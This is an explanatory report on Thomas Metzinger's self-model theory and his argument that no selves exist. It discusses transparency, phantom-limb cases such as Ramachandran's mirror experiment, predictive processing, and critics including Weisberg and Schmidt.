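# Metzinger's self-model theory and the dispute over whether selves exist

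## What a self is supposed to be, and what Metzinger denies

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind born in 1958, developed the self-model theory of subjectivity to explain how anyone comes to have the experience of being someone. He claims that nobody ever was or had a self. In *Being No One*, his main statement of the theory, Metzinger (2003) accepted only "phenomenal selves", meaning selves as they appear in conscious experience, which he took to be ongoing processes rather than things.

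Metzinger denies the existence of only one thing, an inner thing that the experience of being someone seems to reveal. He accepts that human organisms exist, that they are conscious and that they can become persons. He also accepts the experience itself, since that is what he wants to explain. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, a summary for brain researchers, Metzinger (2008) counted both this experience and its constantly changing contents among the things that exist. On his account, some organisms run a model of themselves that they cannot recognise as a model, and having such a model is what it takes to feel like someone.

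### Four features of the supposed self

In *Précis*, a short guide to *Being No One*, Metzinger (2005) named three features that people experience themselves as having. Substantiality is being an entity that could in principle exist all by itself. Essence is having an unchangeable innermost core, a fixed set of intrinsic properties, that makes one what one is. Individuality is being unique and indivisible. In this report, a "substantial self" means a self with all three features.

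Substantiality is the most demanding condition. In the 2008 summary, Metzinger defined it as the ability to go on existing even if the body, the brain and everything else disappeared. His *Das Selbst* (2016), an article for a German handbook of metaphysics, adds that a substance lasts through time and is one of the basic building blocks of reality. An immortal soul might meet this condition, but a human body or a bicycle would not, so some critics suspect that Metzinger denies only a kind of thing few people need. Graham Harman, in *The Problem With Metzinger*, complains that the denial repeats a familiar way of reducing individuals of any kind to their material or their effects. However, *Structuring the Self, a new metaphysical enterprise*, which introduces a 2019 book on the subject, describes the view of the self as an individual object as the orthodox one, so Metzinger's target is not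 a straw man.

Causal autonomy is a further feature that does not follow from the other three. People commonly take themselves to start their own thoughts and actions. A causally autonomous self would do so by powers of its own, beyond those of the organism's processes. *Das Selbst* pictures it as a homunculus, a little man in the head who initiates actions and looks at inner images, and holds that cognitive science can do without him. Someone could believe in a soul that merely watches, or in a self that controls the body and dies with it, so an argument against substance does not rule out autonomy, or vice versa.

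Galen Strawson is a materialist who believes in selves. According to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, he holds that people naturally conceive of the self as a single, persistent, mental thing that has experiences, acts, has a personality and is distinct from the whole human being. He considers persistence, agency, personality and distinctness inessential. The self he defends is a single mental thing that has experiences but need not last or do anything, so arguments against an immortal soul do not refute him.

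Such disagreements lead Schmidt (2021) to warn, in *Self-Experience and the Feeling of Being Oneself*, that what philosophers take a self to be will shape what they find when they look for one. Richard Swinburne asks whether we are bodies or souls, which already assumes that a self is a thing. Dan Zahavi asks how the self features in conscious life. Eric Olson thinks that once we have accounted for people, their mental features and their relation to their bodies, there is nothing left for "the self" to refer to.

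### Self, person, organism and subject

When a nurse sleeps without dreaming, the organism lies in bed all night, breathing and digesting. The person is there too, at least in the sense that the nurse still has a name, a job and a promise to keep. According to *Das Selbst*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson regarded a person as a fundamental entity with both mental and physical properties. Metzinger ties the notion of a person to rationality, morality and people's recognition of one another.

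A subject of experience is whoever or whatever has experiences. A nurse in dreamless sleep has none. The organism survives, but whether a subject still exists during that sleep depends on one's metaphysics.

The self would be something else, an inner item that stayed the same from last night to this morning and that the nurse either has or fundamentally is. Metzinger describes her waking without it. The organism activates its conscious self-model because it now needs to coordinate sensation with movement and to attend to and control its body as a whole. As a result, the nurse feels like herself, here, in this bed. On his account, that feeling is her phenomenal self, and no further self has woken up.

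People often use "self" to mean an active knower, or the point from which someone has a perspective on the world. *Das Selbst* considers a version of the proposal that the self is the organism, on which we pick out individuals by their position in space and time. This works well for bodies, but Metzinger argues that no list of places and times fully captures a knower or a point of view.

The claim that nobody *was or had* a self denies both that we are selves and that we have them, and the idea that we have them is easier to refute. Metzinger (2013), in *Empirische Perspektiven aus Sicht der Selbstmodell-Theorie der Subjektivität*, an expanded German version of the 2008 summary, points out that nobody has a self in the way one has a heart or a bicycle. If I have a self, somebody must already be there to have it, a self behind the self. If my self is something in me, then the thing I am identical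 with is only a part of me. The word "I" misleads here because it looks like the name of an inner object, but it refers to whoever is speaking. This is a good argument against the careless phrase "having a self", but it doesn't refute someone who says that she is a self, and *Das Selbst* concedes that studying the word "I" does not address the problem of conscious experience.

The distinction between the subject and the phenomenal self causes the most trouble later on. In 1890, William James separated the "Me", which a person experiences as herself, from the "I", which does the experiencing. Woźniak (2018), in *“I” and “Me”*, argues that these raise independent problems. The problem of the Me concerns a particular content of consciousness, such as the look of my own face or the feel of my own hand. The problem of the I is why experience has a subject at all, and who or what that subject is.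 Metzinger's theory is primarily an account of the Me. In 2008, however, he denied that either selves *or subjects* are among the irreducible constituents of reality, which raises the question of whether an account of the Me can also support a denial about subjects.

### Descartes, Hume and Kant

René Descartes gave the substantial self its classic defence in the seventeenth century. He found that he could doubt whether he had a body, but not whether he was thinking, because doubting is itself thinking. He concluded that he was a thinking thing: a simple, indivisible, non-material substance whose essence is thought. Few people dispute that he was thinking. The weak step is his inference that the thinker is a non-material substance, since it might be a living body that cannot tell, just by thinking, that it is one.

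David Hume looked inwards for a self and found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. "I can never catch myself at any time without a perception", he wrote. He replaced the self with a bundle of perceptions, a view that Buddhist philosophers had already discussed for many centuries. He also explained why we believe in a self. As *Das Selbst* retells it, we experience both constant change and sameness over time, and we invent a substance to reconcile the two.

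Failing to find a self proves little if a self is not the sort of thing one could find by searching. Immanuel Kant is more careful. He held that the thought "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations, or they would be nothing to me. But this "I" is only the form that my thoughts share, and it presents no object. Anyone who infers from it a simple substance that lasts through time mistakes a condition of thinking for knowledge of a thing. Kant's point counts against Descartes but does not establish that there is no soul.

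Metzinger faces the same difficulty. *Splendor and misery of self-models* (Metzinger, Limanowski and Millière, 2018) opens with the interviewers asking Metzinger whether he is a self right now. He replies with questions, one of them very close to Hume: "Could I ever catch myself, epistemically, in my substantiality?" He adds that if he were not a self, he would not know how to tell that either. So introspection will not decide the matter for him, and he needs another method. At the end of *Das Selbst* he suggests that a denial of selves may succeed only if it also explains why people remain convinced that some self must exist, despite every argument against it. He looks for that explanation in how brains represent things.

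### Vehicle and content

A representation stands for something, as a map stands for a town. The map's vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing, a sheet of paper with ink on it. Its content is what it shows, for instance that a bridge lies north of the church. The vehicle and the content have different properties. For example, a sheet thirty centimetres wide can show a much wider bridge. The town itself is distinct from both. If the mapmaker drew in a bridge that was never built, the map would still have a content, but the town would have no such bridge.

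In the *Précis* Metzinger applies the distinction between vehicle and content to someone looking at a sheet of paper. The vehicle is a process in her brain, and nothing about that process is paper-like. The content is that a sheet of paper is here now. He divides content into two kinds. *Intentional* content depends on whether the sheet really exists and on whether the brain state is a reliable guide to the world. *Phenomenal* content is whatever would stay the same if she were hallucinating the sheet, and he holds that internal properties of her nervous system determine it completely. Unlike a map-reader, who can see that she is holding a map, someone looking at a sheet of paper ordinarily notices only the paper. Metzinger calls this feature of conscious representation transparency.

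In the nurse's case, the vehicle of the self-model is a pattern of activity spread widely across her brain. Its content includes her present bodily sensations, her mood and the thoughts she is having. The model represents the organism as a whole. According to Metzinger, none of these is the self, since the pattern of activity is a complex brain state and the organism is just an organism.

On the content he offers two formulations. One could say, in a metaphorical sense, that you *are* the content of your self-model. He thinks it perhaps better to say that we are systems that constantly confuse themselves with that content. The obvious retort is to ask who is confused, if nobody is there. Metzinger's answer is that the organism is, because a system without a self can perfectly well misunderstand itself. I̶t̶ ̶

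works only if an organism can take itself to be something without already being a subject in the sense that calls for a self, and some of his opponents deny exactly that.

### The books and the rival answers

Metzinger first set out the theory in *Subjekt und Selbstmodell* (1993), his habilitation thesis, the second dissertation traditionally required of future professors in Germany. Lang and Viertbauer's *Editorial* (2026), which introduces a journal issue on his work, places the theory between two better-known positions. Daniel Dennett treats the self chiefly as a narrative construction, while Paul and Patricia Churchland expect neurobiology to replace our everyday notions of mental states altogether. Metzinger shares their naturalism but insists that a theory must do justice to the immediate experience of selfhood. By 2008 he was calling the 1993 version outdated and referring readers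 to *Being No One*.

*The Ego Tunnel* (2009) presented the same denial to a general audience, and Metzinger says the book also addresses the ethical, cultural and social consequences of consciousness research. *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024) turns to meditation and collects more than 500 reports of "pure awareness". According to New Books Network, a podcast publisher, they come from a large study of meditators in 57 countries. The earlier books explain how the experience of being someone arises. These reports matter to the dispute about selves because they bear on whether consciousness can occur without that experience.

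Philosophers who think that selves exist have given three main accounts of what a self is. In *The Experiential Self*, Zahavi (2011) defends a thin self, which is just the first-personal way in which anyone has any experience. Others hold that the self is a substance, or that it emerges from the organisation of a living body and has features or powers that the body's parts lack. A third group, including Jakob Hohwy and John Michael, accepts that the brain models a self. They identify the self with the hidden causes within the organism that the model represents.

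## How a self-model produces the experience of being someone

Metzinger's case against all three groups depends on his explanation of how the experience of being someone arises. He starts with a consciousness that contains a world but no self, and adds features until an organism experiences itself as someone.

One patient's experience illustrates every step. Philip had lost his left arm but still felt it, frozen in an awkward position, and he thought moving it might ease the pain. The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran stood a mirror upright in an open cardboard box and asked Philip to put his right hand on one side and imagine his phantom hand on the other. Philip saw the reflection of his right hand where his left hand would have been. When he tried to move both hands together, he cried out that his left arm was "plugged in again" and that he could feel the elbow and wrist moving.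 The arm felt frozen again when he closed his eyes, and the movement returned when he opened them.

Metzinger (2004), in *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, explains what he means by a self-model using Ramachandran's account of Philip, a patient with a phantom limb. Many other patients also feel their phantom limb far more vividly while they watch the mirror, according to Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018) in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*.

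### A world with nobody in it

In *Being No One*, Metzinger proposes ten constraints, which are features he thinks a theory of conscious representation must account for. He discusses six of them in the *Précis*. Three are enough for what he calls minimal consciousness, the mere presence of a world.

Globality means that conscious information is available to many of an organism's abilities at once. Someone who sees a red cup can attend to it, reach for it, remember it and talk about it. The cup also appears as part of a single world. But some conscious information is not available to every ability. People can see differences between shades of colour that are too fine to remember or form concepts of. Metzinger therefore requires only that conscious contents be available for attention and the control of movement, so a creature without language could meet the requirement.

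Presentationality means that whatever we experience, we experience now. Even a memory of last summer comes to mind in the present. A complete physical description of the universe would not specify which moment is now, and the brain takes time to process its signals. Metzinger concludes that the experienced present is a construction and that all conscious experience is, strictly speaking, a form of memory.

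Transparency means that the organism notices only the world and not its model of it, as with the sheet of paper. A creature with only these three features would experience one undivided world in a frozen instant. Metzinger calls this "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness" and suspects that no actual creature has it.

Metzinger brings his account closer to human experience by adding three features. Convolved holism means that experienced wholes contain smaller wholes, as a body contains a hand and the hand a finger. Dynamicity adds duration and change. Perspectivalness centres the experienced world on a subject. He thinks consciousness can occur without a perspective, citing severe depersonalisation and some religious experiences, so he is not committed to the view that all consciousness includes the experience of being someone.

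Philip's phantom arm has all six features. It is in the room beside his right arm, and he can attend to it and complain about it. He feels it now. It seems to him to be an arm, not a picture of one. It has an elbow and a wrist and belongs to a body. It moves when he is in front of the mirror. He also feels it from the inside, as nobody else in the room can.

### A model of the whole organism

Metzinger thinks two processes together produce the human self-model. The body constantly sends signals to the brain, and the brain keeps generating hypotheses about the organism's present state, which those signals correct. The model covers hidden processes as well as outward ones, so it may represent both where an arm is and that the organism is attending to the arm. The phenomenal self-model is the part that the brain has integrated into its overall model of the world. Other parts can guide behaviour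 unconsciously.

Organisms need something like a self-model to control their bodies. Metzinger cites a 1970 proof by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The proof gives a reason to expect self-models, but it applies to all regulators, conscious or not, so it doesn't explain why having a self-model should feel like being someone.

Metzinger calls the content of the self-model the best available hypothesis about the state of the system. The model relies more on hypothesis when bodily signals are scarce. In weightlessness, for example, the balance organs no longer register which way is down, and astronauts tend to lose the feeling that their body has a top and a bottom. According to an anecdote Metzinger reports, a colleague can restore the feeling by touching the sole of the astronaut's foot, or reverse it by tapping the astronaut's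 head.

He explains phantom limbs in the same way. Some patients can move their phantoms at will. Their motor cortex still sends commands to the missing limb, and other brain areas monitor those commands. Since there is no feedback from the limb to show that it didn't move, the self-model comes to show a moving arm. Other phantoms are paralysed, perhaps because nerve damage had paralysed the real arm before the amputation, or because the brain has gone too long without confirmation of movement. The mirror gave Philip's brain a visual substitute for that confirmation.

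Metzinger writes of Ramachandran's mirror experiment, "What is moving in this experiment is the phenomenal self-model". This is loose by his own distinction between a model's vehicle, the brain process that carries it, and its content, which is what it represents. Only the content moved, in the sense that Philip's phantom arm had felt frozen and now felt as if it were moving. In 2008 Metzinger went further and wrote that Ramachandran had demonstrated the existence of the human self-model. The experiment does show that a felt arm can change while the body stays as it was, and a model of the body explains this well. However, Philip felt like someone throughout, and the mirror altered one limb of the body he experienced as his. The case is therefore much better evidence about how people experience parts of themselves than about why they experience themselves as anyone at all.

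In 2004, Metzinger argued that the self-model, the brain's model of its own organism, differs from the brain's other models because only it has a permanent source of input from inside the organism. Input from chairs and other people comes and goes, but signals from the muscles, viscera and balance organs continue for as long as someone is conscious. These signals provide a constant background against which everything else changes, and Metzinger thinks this makes the body the centre of the experienced world.

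Phantom limbs complicate the answer, because a missing arm sends no signals. The psychologist Ronald Melzack found phantoms in at least a fifth of people born without a limb and in half of those who lost one before the age of six. He proposed that the brain contains a partly innate network that keeps producing the pattern of an intact body even without input. Metzinger welcomes this proposal, but it changes what anchors the self-model. If the network's own activity can sustain a felt arm, live bodily signals are not needed for every part of the self-model, though they may still be needed for the model as a whole.

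### Mineness, selfhood and perspective

Metzinger wants to explain three properties of ordinary experience. Mineness is the sense that a leg, a thought or a decision belongs to me. Selfhood is the sense of being someone. Perspectivalness, when he treats it as something to explain, is the fact that my experienced world has a fixed centre, which is me. In his German summary, Metzinger distinguishes mineness from selfhood by scope, since mineness concerns how a part relates to a whole, while selfhood is identification with the body or the person as a whole.

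Metzinger argues that a conscious state has "mineness", the feeling of being one's own, when the brain has embedded its representation of that state in the phenomenal self-model. When the embedding fails, the state may still be conscious but seem to come from elsewhere. For example, some people with schizophrenia experience thoughts that seem to be someone else's. On Metzinger's account, their brains have failed to integrate these thoughts into the self-model and so represent them as part of the outside world.

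Metzinger discusses a 68-year-old woman, described by the neurologist Daniel Geschwind and colleagues, who had a stroke in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Her left hand unbuttoned her gown, crushed cups on her tray and fought her right hand while she was answering the phone. She said it was as if someone "from the moon" were controlling it. As Metzinger reads the case, she still experienced the moving arm as hers, but not the acts. Mineness can therefore attach to a limb without attaching to its actions. Similarly, before Philip looked in the mirror, he experienced the frozen arm as his but couldn't move it.

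This account may only redescribe what it should explain. If the sole evidence that a thought is no longer part of the self-model is that it no longer feels like the patient's own, then "not integrated" is another way of saying "not mine". The stroke case is less open to this objection because doctors could locate the damage independently of what the woman said, and the damage plausibly cut off communication between the movement areas of the two hemispheres. Metzinger acknowledged in 2004 that researchers knew little or nothing about the mechanisms of several of the other disorders.

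### From a model of the system to an experienced self

A model of the whole organism is not yet an experienced self, an objection Metzinger raises against his own theory. He imagines a "malicious opponent" who accuses him of cheating with the word "self". A process directed at the system running it produces a picture of that system, as happens in plenty of machines, but it doesn't follow that this is a picture *of a self*. A property dualist, who holds that conscious properties exist in addition to physical ones, could add that an organism might have such a model at the centre of its model of the world without experiencing itself as someone.

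Metzinger attributes the experience of being someone to transparency. The *Précis* defines a conscious representation as transparent to the degree that introspective attention cannot reach the earlier stages of the processing that produced it. The more of those stages a person can attend to, the more opaque the representation is, and the more easily she can recognise it as a product of her own mind. For example, someone looking at a line drawing of a cube ordinarily just sees a cube, but when it flips from one orientation to the other, she can briefly notice that she is seeing an interpretation.

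Metzinger suggests that the brain may build its perceptual representations so quickly and reliably that its slower self-monitoring processes never detect the earlier stages of this construction. There was little selection pressure to change this, because an animal that took its perceptions to be the world itself, a naive realist, saved effort and usually did well enough.

Transparency in this sense does not make people infallible about their own minds. Metzinger (2018), in *Dretske on transparency*, illustrates this with Anton's syndrome, in which people whose visual cortex no longer works deny that they are blind. They confabulate about what they see and don't notice that anything is missing. A theory of transparency has to explain the feeling of direct access to one's own mind, but that feeling is poor evidence that the access is reliable.

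The decisive step is to apply transparency to the self-model. If that model is transparent, the organism will experience its content as itself, directly present. Metzinger regards this as a conceptual necessity, provided that the organism meets all the other conditions for conscious experience. The proviso is needed because only conscious representations can be transparent or opaque. Transparency therefore cannot explain why anything is conscious, and property dualists can keep their doubts on that question. Metzinger is answering the narrower question of why a conscious organism should feel like someone.

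Philip's case helps show what kind of ignorance this is. He called his arm a phantom, so he knew it wasn't there, but knowing this didn't change how it felt. Braun and colleagues write that patients at the mirror "phenomenally 'forget'" that their mind is representing the limb. The patients haven't literally forgotten this. They can think about the process that produces the arm, but they can't attend to it.

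### Bodies, feelings and thoughts

Some parts of the self-model are more transparent than others. Metzinger holds that the bodily part is generally fully transparent, so people experience their hands as hands and a pain as something simply given. Reasoning is opaque, in that someone working out whether she is getting ill knows that she is forming thoughts about her body and that those thoughts may be wrong.

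Emotions can switch between being transparent and being opaque. While I trust a friend, I seem to perceive directly that she is trustworthy. If she lets me down, I suddenly see my trust as an attitude I had, and a mistaken one. Metzinger thinks the opaque part of the self-model allows human beings to distinguish appearance from reality in their own case. He remarks that he could not have written the *Précis* without it. To understand his theory, readers must also be able to think of themselves as the content of a model, even if they go on feeling as they did before.

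In the *Précis*, Metzinger says that a person who reasons about her body is well aware that her thoughts are representations, and that they still feel fully like her own. So opacity alone doesn't remove mineness, contrary to a common summary of the theory. Braun and colleagues, for example, take Metzinger to say that a self-representation must become transparent before anyone can experience it as mine. They suggest that patients who disown a thought, a limb or their whole body may have self-representations that are too opaque. But disowned thoughts need an explanation other than opacity, and Metzinger already offers one when he claims that the brain has failed to integrate them. Within his theory, integration accounts for mineness, and transparency accounts for selfhood.

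### Endless self-modelling, and what full opacity would do

Metzinger also argues that transparency saves the brain from an endless task. If an organism tried to model itself completely, the model would have to include the fact that the organism is modelling itself. Including that fact would create a new one, that the organism is modelling itself as modelling itself, and the model would have to include this too. Each addition would require another, and the process would soon use up the brain's resources.

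To break the loop, the system needs something it treats as simply there, without tracing it back to another act of representing. Metzinger proposes that the transparent self serves this purpose, and he calls the idea the "principle of necessary self-reification". He offers it as a hypothesis about why transparent self-models evolved.

The regress argument shows that self-modelling has to stop somewhere, but not that it has to stop before the organism can recognise its self-model as a model. A map can bear the words "this is a map" without a second map to depict those words, and a brain might likewise label its self-model as a model without modelling the label. People do something similar whenever they realise that a belief about themselves is only a belief, and no infinite regress follows. The bodily self-model may lack such a label because leaving it out saves effort, but the threat of a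 regress adds little to that explanation.

Metzinger holds that transparency produces selfhood, so he predicts that the experience of being someone would disappear if a conscious self-model became entirely opaque and nothing else changed. Lucid dreams partly meet this condition. A lucid dreamer knows that she is dreaming and may experience the whole scene around her as the work of her own mind, but she still seems real to herself. To meet the condition fully, she would have to experience herself as a dream character too. Metzinger calls such a state "system-consciousness" because the organism would still have a conscious model of itself but would no longer take that model for a self.

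Metzinger has wavered on whether this ever happens. In the *Précis* he wrote that a wholly opaque self-representation never seems to exist, because people always think about themselves against a background of transparent bodily experience. In Metzinger and colleagues' 2018 interview, he said that it had quite obviously happened to human beings for millennia, though he called his own analysis of it "highly dubious". The evidence would have to come from people who remember the state as an episode in their own lives, which is hard to explain if they had no sense of being someone at the time. Even an undisputed case would support only half of his claim, that transparency is necessary for selfhood, because something else may be necessary as well.

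### "I am someone now deciding to get up"

At this stage the organism feels like someone, but it does not experience itself as looking at or wanting anything. Metzinger therefore distinguishes a phenomenal self from a phenomenal subject, which is a model of the system as acting and experiencing. One of his examples is the experience a person might report as "I am someone now deciding to get up and get some more juice".

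The words "I am someone" express the transparent self-model. Getting up is the goal, which the brain represents as an action successfully completed. "Deciding" expresses the relation between the self and this goal. Metzinger's main point is that the brain represents this relation too, which he compares to an arrow from the self to its object. He calls the whole structure the phenomenal model of the intentionality relation. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way mental states are directed at things, so a plainer name is the model of the subject-object relation.

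The two ends of the arrow can differ in transparency. When a person decides to get up for juice, the goal is opaque because she knows the juice is still only a plan, but she does not experience herself as a plan or a model. When she looks at the book in her hands, both ends are transparent. She just sees the book with her own eyes and is not aware of her visual cortex. Metzinger stresses that such experience need not be accurate so long as it helps the organism to act. The experience of deciding therefore cannot settle whether a conscious decision causes what follows it.

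A subject's relation to an object can also become the object of another such relation. I can want to want something, or notice that I am about to act and stop myself. I can watch you watching a third person. Metzinger thinks human introspection and social life grew out of this ability to represent one relation within another. He predicts that if the model of the subject-object relation collapsed, conscious states might continue, but nobody would experience them from a first-person perspective.

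Philip had this structure before he looked in the mirror. Every morning he tried to move his arm, so he experienced himself as directed at a goal, but nothing moved. With the mirror in place, he could say, "I can move my arm again." The mirror changed whether he experienced his attempts as succeeding, but it did not give him a perspective or a will.

In *Being all that we can be*, a critical review of *Being No One*, Josh Weisberg objects that the theory "makes too much of the system phenomenal" (conscious). He proposes instead that the self-model becomes conscious when the brain integrates it into an unconscious model of the subject-object relation. This proposal is in the spirit of higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious because the organism represents itself as being in that state, and that this representation need not itself be conscious.

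One advantage of Weisberg's version is that the model relating me to my goal is unconscious, so he doesn't have to explain what makes it conscious. His version also seems to fit absorbed activity better. Someone engrossed in a novel follows the story and may not notice that she is reading, though her brain must still keep track of where her eyes are on the page.

Metzinger conceded many of Weisberg's points in *Reply to Weisberg* (2006). In the 2018 interview he called the review probably his favourite and agreed that unconscious mechanisms and an evolutionary story must underlie the conscious model. He pointed to work he published in 2003 with the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese on how the motor system represents relations between an organism and an object, such as grasping. He conjectured that brains first modelled such physical relations and later reused the scheme for mental ones, such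 as attending to something or grasping an idea. He admitted he had not followed the empirical research for a long time, and said his notion of the model had since partly become that of an epistemic agent model, a model of oneself as directing one's own attention and thought.

This reply grants less than it seems to, because Metzinger accepts only that the conscious model has unconscious precursors. Weisberg claims that an unconscious model makes the self-model conscious, and which kind of model evolved first does not settle their disagreement. The issue affects how much of the theory is about experience. If Weisberg is right, the arrow from self to object may be part of what makes experience possible and need not appear in experience itself.

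### The problem of the chair

Someone who looks at a chair cannot attend to the earlier stages of her visual processing, so the chair seems simply to be there. Her representation of it is as transparent as any representation of her body, yet she does not take herself to be the chair. Transparency therefore explains why she takes whatever she represents to be real, but it does not by itself explain why one of those things seems to be *her*.

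Metzinger can reply that he never relied on transparency alone. In the interview he claims that transparency leads to identification "for conscious self-representations". As Braun and colleagues spell this out, a person takes transparent content to be real, and if the content is also self-representational, she experiences it as hers. A chair is real to her but isn't part of what her self-model represents. This is a fair answer as far as it goes, but it depends mostly on what counts as "self-representational".

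The "self" in "self-model" must mean more than "about the organism that has the representation". A man may glance at a shop window, see a shabby stranger and only then realise that he is looking at his own reflection. His first perception was transparent and represented him, but it did not present him *as himself*. The self-model must therefore represent the organism in some special way, which Metzinger needs to explain.

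The anchoring in internal signals is his best candidate. The man constantly receives signals from his own muscles and viscera, and none from the figure in the glass. These signals also guide his movements directly. If he feels that he is falling, he puts out a hand without first working out who is falling. A model with this source and this use differs greatly from a model of a chair, and it is easy to see why an organism would treat it differently.

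It remains unclear why this difference should amount to the experience of being someone. Constant internal signals could make one body the most familiar and useful object in the experienced world, and a transparent model of that object would then present a real body at the centre of that world. To get from "this body is here" to "I am here", the organism has to identify with the body, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Metzinger may be right that nothing more is needed, and that using a transparent body model in this way is what it is to feel like someone. But then the model's source and use explain at least as much as its transparency does, and he goes too far in calling transparency the "decisive" characteristic of selfhood.

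### Restating the model as a prediction

Since about 2010, a number of researchers have recast self-models in terms of predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to revise its predictions. Limanowski and Blankenburg (2013), in *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle*, connect this work with Metzinger's theory. They start from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that living things stay alive by avoiding surprising sensory states. "Surprise" is a technical term here. It measures how improbable a sensory input *s* is according to the brain's model *m*. The brain cannot compute surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity called free energy:

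F = −ln p(s | m) + D

The first term is the surprise. D measures how far the brain's current estimate of the input's causes is from the best estimate the model allows. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. An organism that keeps free energy low therefore also keeps surprise low. It can do this by changing its predictions, which is perception, or by acting to make the input match them.

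An organism's body causes some of its sensory input, so its brain must model the body to predict that input well. On this view, the self-model is the part of the brain's predictive model that represents the organism. Limanowski and Blankenburg note that this fits well with Metzinger's description of the self-model as the best current hypothesis about the system. A hypothesis is best in this sense if it accounts for the input better than its competitors, even if it isn't true.

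Philip's experience makes sense in these terms. With his eyes open, he tries to move his left hand and sees what looks like a left hand moving. Of the two hypotheses, that his arm is moving and that it is frozen, only the first predicts what he sees. When he shuts his eyes, the frozen arm becomes the better hypothesis again. But Philip also knows about the mirror, which explains the sight too, so a predictive account has to explain why that knowledge doesn't override the impression that his arm is moving. The brain may resolve the conflict between vision and movement at a lower level, leaving little error for his general knowledge to correct.

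In his 2018 chapter on Dretske, Metzinger suggests that transparent representation may have the function of marking something as a fact, and that it may depend on high model evidence and counterfactual depth. Model evidence measures how well a model accounts for the input. Counterfactual depth is, roughly, the range of predictions the model makes about how the input would change if one acted differently. Seeing a chair involves a lot of counterfactual depth, since the brain can predict how the chair would look from the side or feel to the touch. In the interview, Metzinger said that the older contrast between vehicle and content might soon look like an artefact of armchair philosophy, and that predictive processing might supply better tools.

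The chair scores well on both measures, so it raises the same problem here as it did for transparency. Limanowski and Blankenburg recognise a version of this problem. They write that sensory information is not in itself specific to the self, and that the brain must relate it to the self at some further level of processing. They draw on a proposal by Matthew Apps and Manos Tsakiris that a high-level representation of the self predicts input to several senses at once. If I see a ball about to hit the chair, I expect to see and hear the impact. If I see it about to hit my knee, I also expect to feel it. My body is ordinarily the only object for which that is true, so the brain can use this to tell its own body from other objects. But the equation leaves open whether an organism that reliably draws this distinction would feel like someone.

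## The argument that no selves exist

Philip, the patient in the mirror experiment, felt two arms but had only one. A model of his body could explain both feelings, so no one could tell from that explanation alone which arm was real. Similarly, even if a transparent self-model fully explains why people feel like someone, selves might still exist, so Metzinger needs a further argument to show that they don't.

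He makes that argument in pieces, in *Being No One*, the *Précis* and "The No-Self Alternative", his chapter in the 2011 *Oxford Handbook of the Self*. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The chief evidence for substantial selves is that people experience themselves as being such selves.
2. A transparent self-model explains this experience without any self.
3. What such a model presents as real need not exist, so its content is not by itself evidence for a self.
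4. No science needs selves to explain anything else, and no conceptual argument shows that there must be any.
5. Theories should leave out whatever neither the evidence nor any explanation requires.
6. So theorists can drop the notion of a self.
7. So no selves exist.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it explains why people would hold a belief whether or not it were true. It has two conclusions, one about what theorists should work with and the other about what the world contains. In the *Précis*, Metzinger states them in consecutive sentences, as if they were equivalent.

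### What an experience can prove

In 1956 the philosopher U. T. Place described the "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of supposing that when people describe how things look or feel to them, they are describing objects on an internal cinema screen. Metzinger gives the example of someone who looks into a red flash, closes their eyes and sees a green afterimage. The experience is real, but it creates no green object, in the head or anywhere else.

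Metzinger puts the mistake in logical terms. Write E for "I experience that", F for "is a self" and ∃x for "there is something". The fallacy is the step from

E(∃x Fx)

to

∃x Fx

The first formula reports how things seem to me, while the second makes a claim about the world.

He adds that the conscious self is much less steady than it seems. It stops in deep sleep and starts again, and familiar bodily feelings and memories make it seem continuous. He concludes that we are "not things, but processes", and that calling the self a thing is false even as a description of experience. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that people experience themselves as substances. If they experience only a process, philosophers have misdescribed the experience and there is no false appearance to explain. *Being No One* allows for both possibilities. It describes selves as either hallucinated or part of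 inaccurate descriptions of experience, in a sentence that *The Problem With Metzinger* quotes.

The *Précis* also uses a thought experiment. A brain without a body, kept alive in a vat, could have exactly the experience of holding a sheet of paper in its own hands. Metzinger concludes that the experience of having hands does not depend on having any. He assumes that the internal state of the nervous system determines how everything seems. Someone who thinks experience requires a living body would deny this. But the thought experiment is hardly necessary for his conclusion, because Philip actually felt a hand that wasn't there.

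Right after the brain-in-a-vat example, Metzinger writes that exposing the fallacy has a "straightforward ontological interpretation", namely that there are no selves. That doesn't follow, because the fallacy and the example only remove a reason to believe in selves and give no reason to think there are none. The brain in the vat has no hands, but most people who feel their hands do have them, and Philip did have a right arm, which felt as real to him as his phantom.

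Metzinger sometimes goes much further in *Being No One* and calls all phenomenal content hallucinatory. Schmidt objects that this would discredit the theory's own evidence, because neuroscientists learn about brains by looking at patients, scans and instruments. Metzinger could make a milder claim. He describes waking experience as an "online" hallucination that sensory input constantly adjusts, and elsewhere he writes only that the objects of experience could *turn out* to be hallucinations. On that reading, the evidence from neuroscience can still stand, but Schmidt points out that the self may also exist, because an experience that needs further support might still be accurate.

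Schmidt also doubts that Metzinger can treat the experience of a self as more suspect than the experience of a table, since any evidence for the table also comes from experience. This objection is too demanding, because other people can see the table, bump into it and measure it, and their experiences can correct mine. Nobody has devised a comparable check for a substantial self.

### What the word "I" refers to

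A follower of Descartes might reply that she is directly aware of her existence and doesn't infer it from how things seem. Metzinger answers, in passages of *Being No One* that Schmidt collects, that feeling in direct contact with something is different from knowing it directly. The contact feels direct because her self-model is transparent. Every thought about oneself passes through the self-model, so "no kind of self-reference is ever truly direct". In Metzinger and colleagues' 2018 interview, he used the term "E-fallacy", which he had coined with the philosopher Jennifer Windt, for the general mistake of treating a state as knowledge because it feels like knowing.

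A thought can refer to its object indirectly. When I telephone a friend, I am talking to her even though masts and cables carry her voice. Metzinger agrees that thoughts about oneself refer to something. On his analysis, a person who thinks "I exist" is justified in believing that some physical system exists and is representing itself at that moment. The underlying argument, which he calls a "naturalist variant of the Cartesian cogito", is that if there is a representation of the system, there must be a system that generated it. Everything else the person believes about that system might be false. Even a barely self-conscious machine, he writes, could safely assume that it had some kind of hardware.

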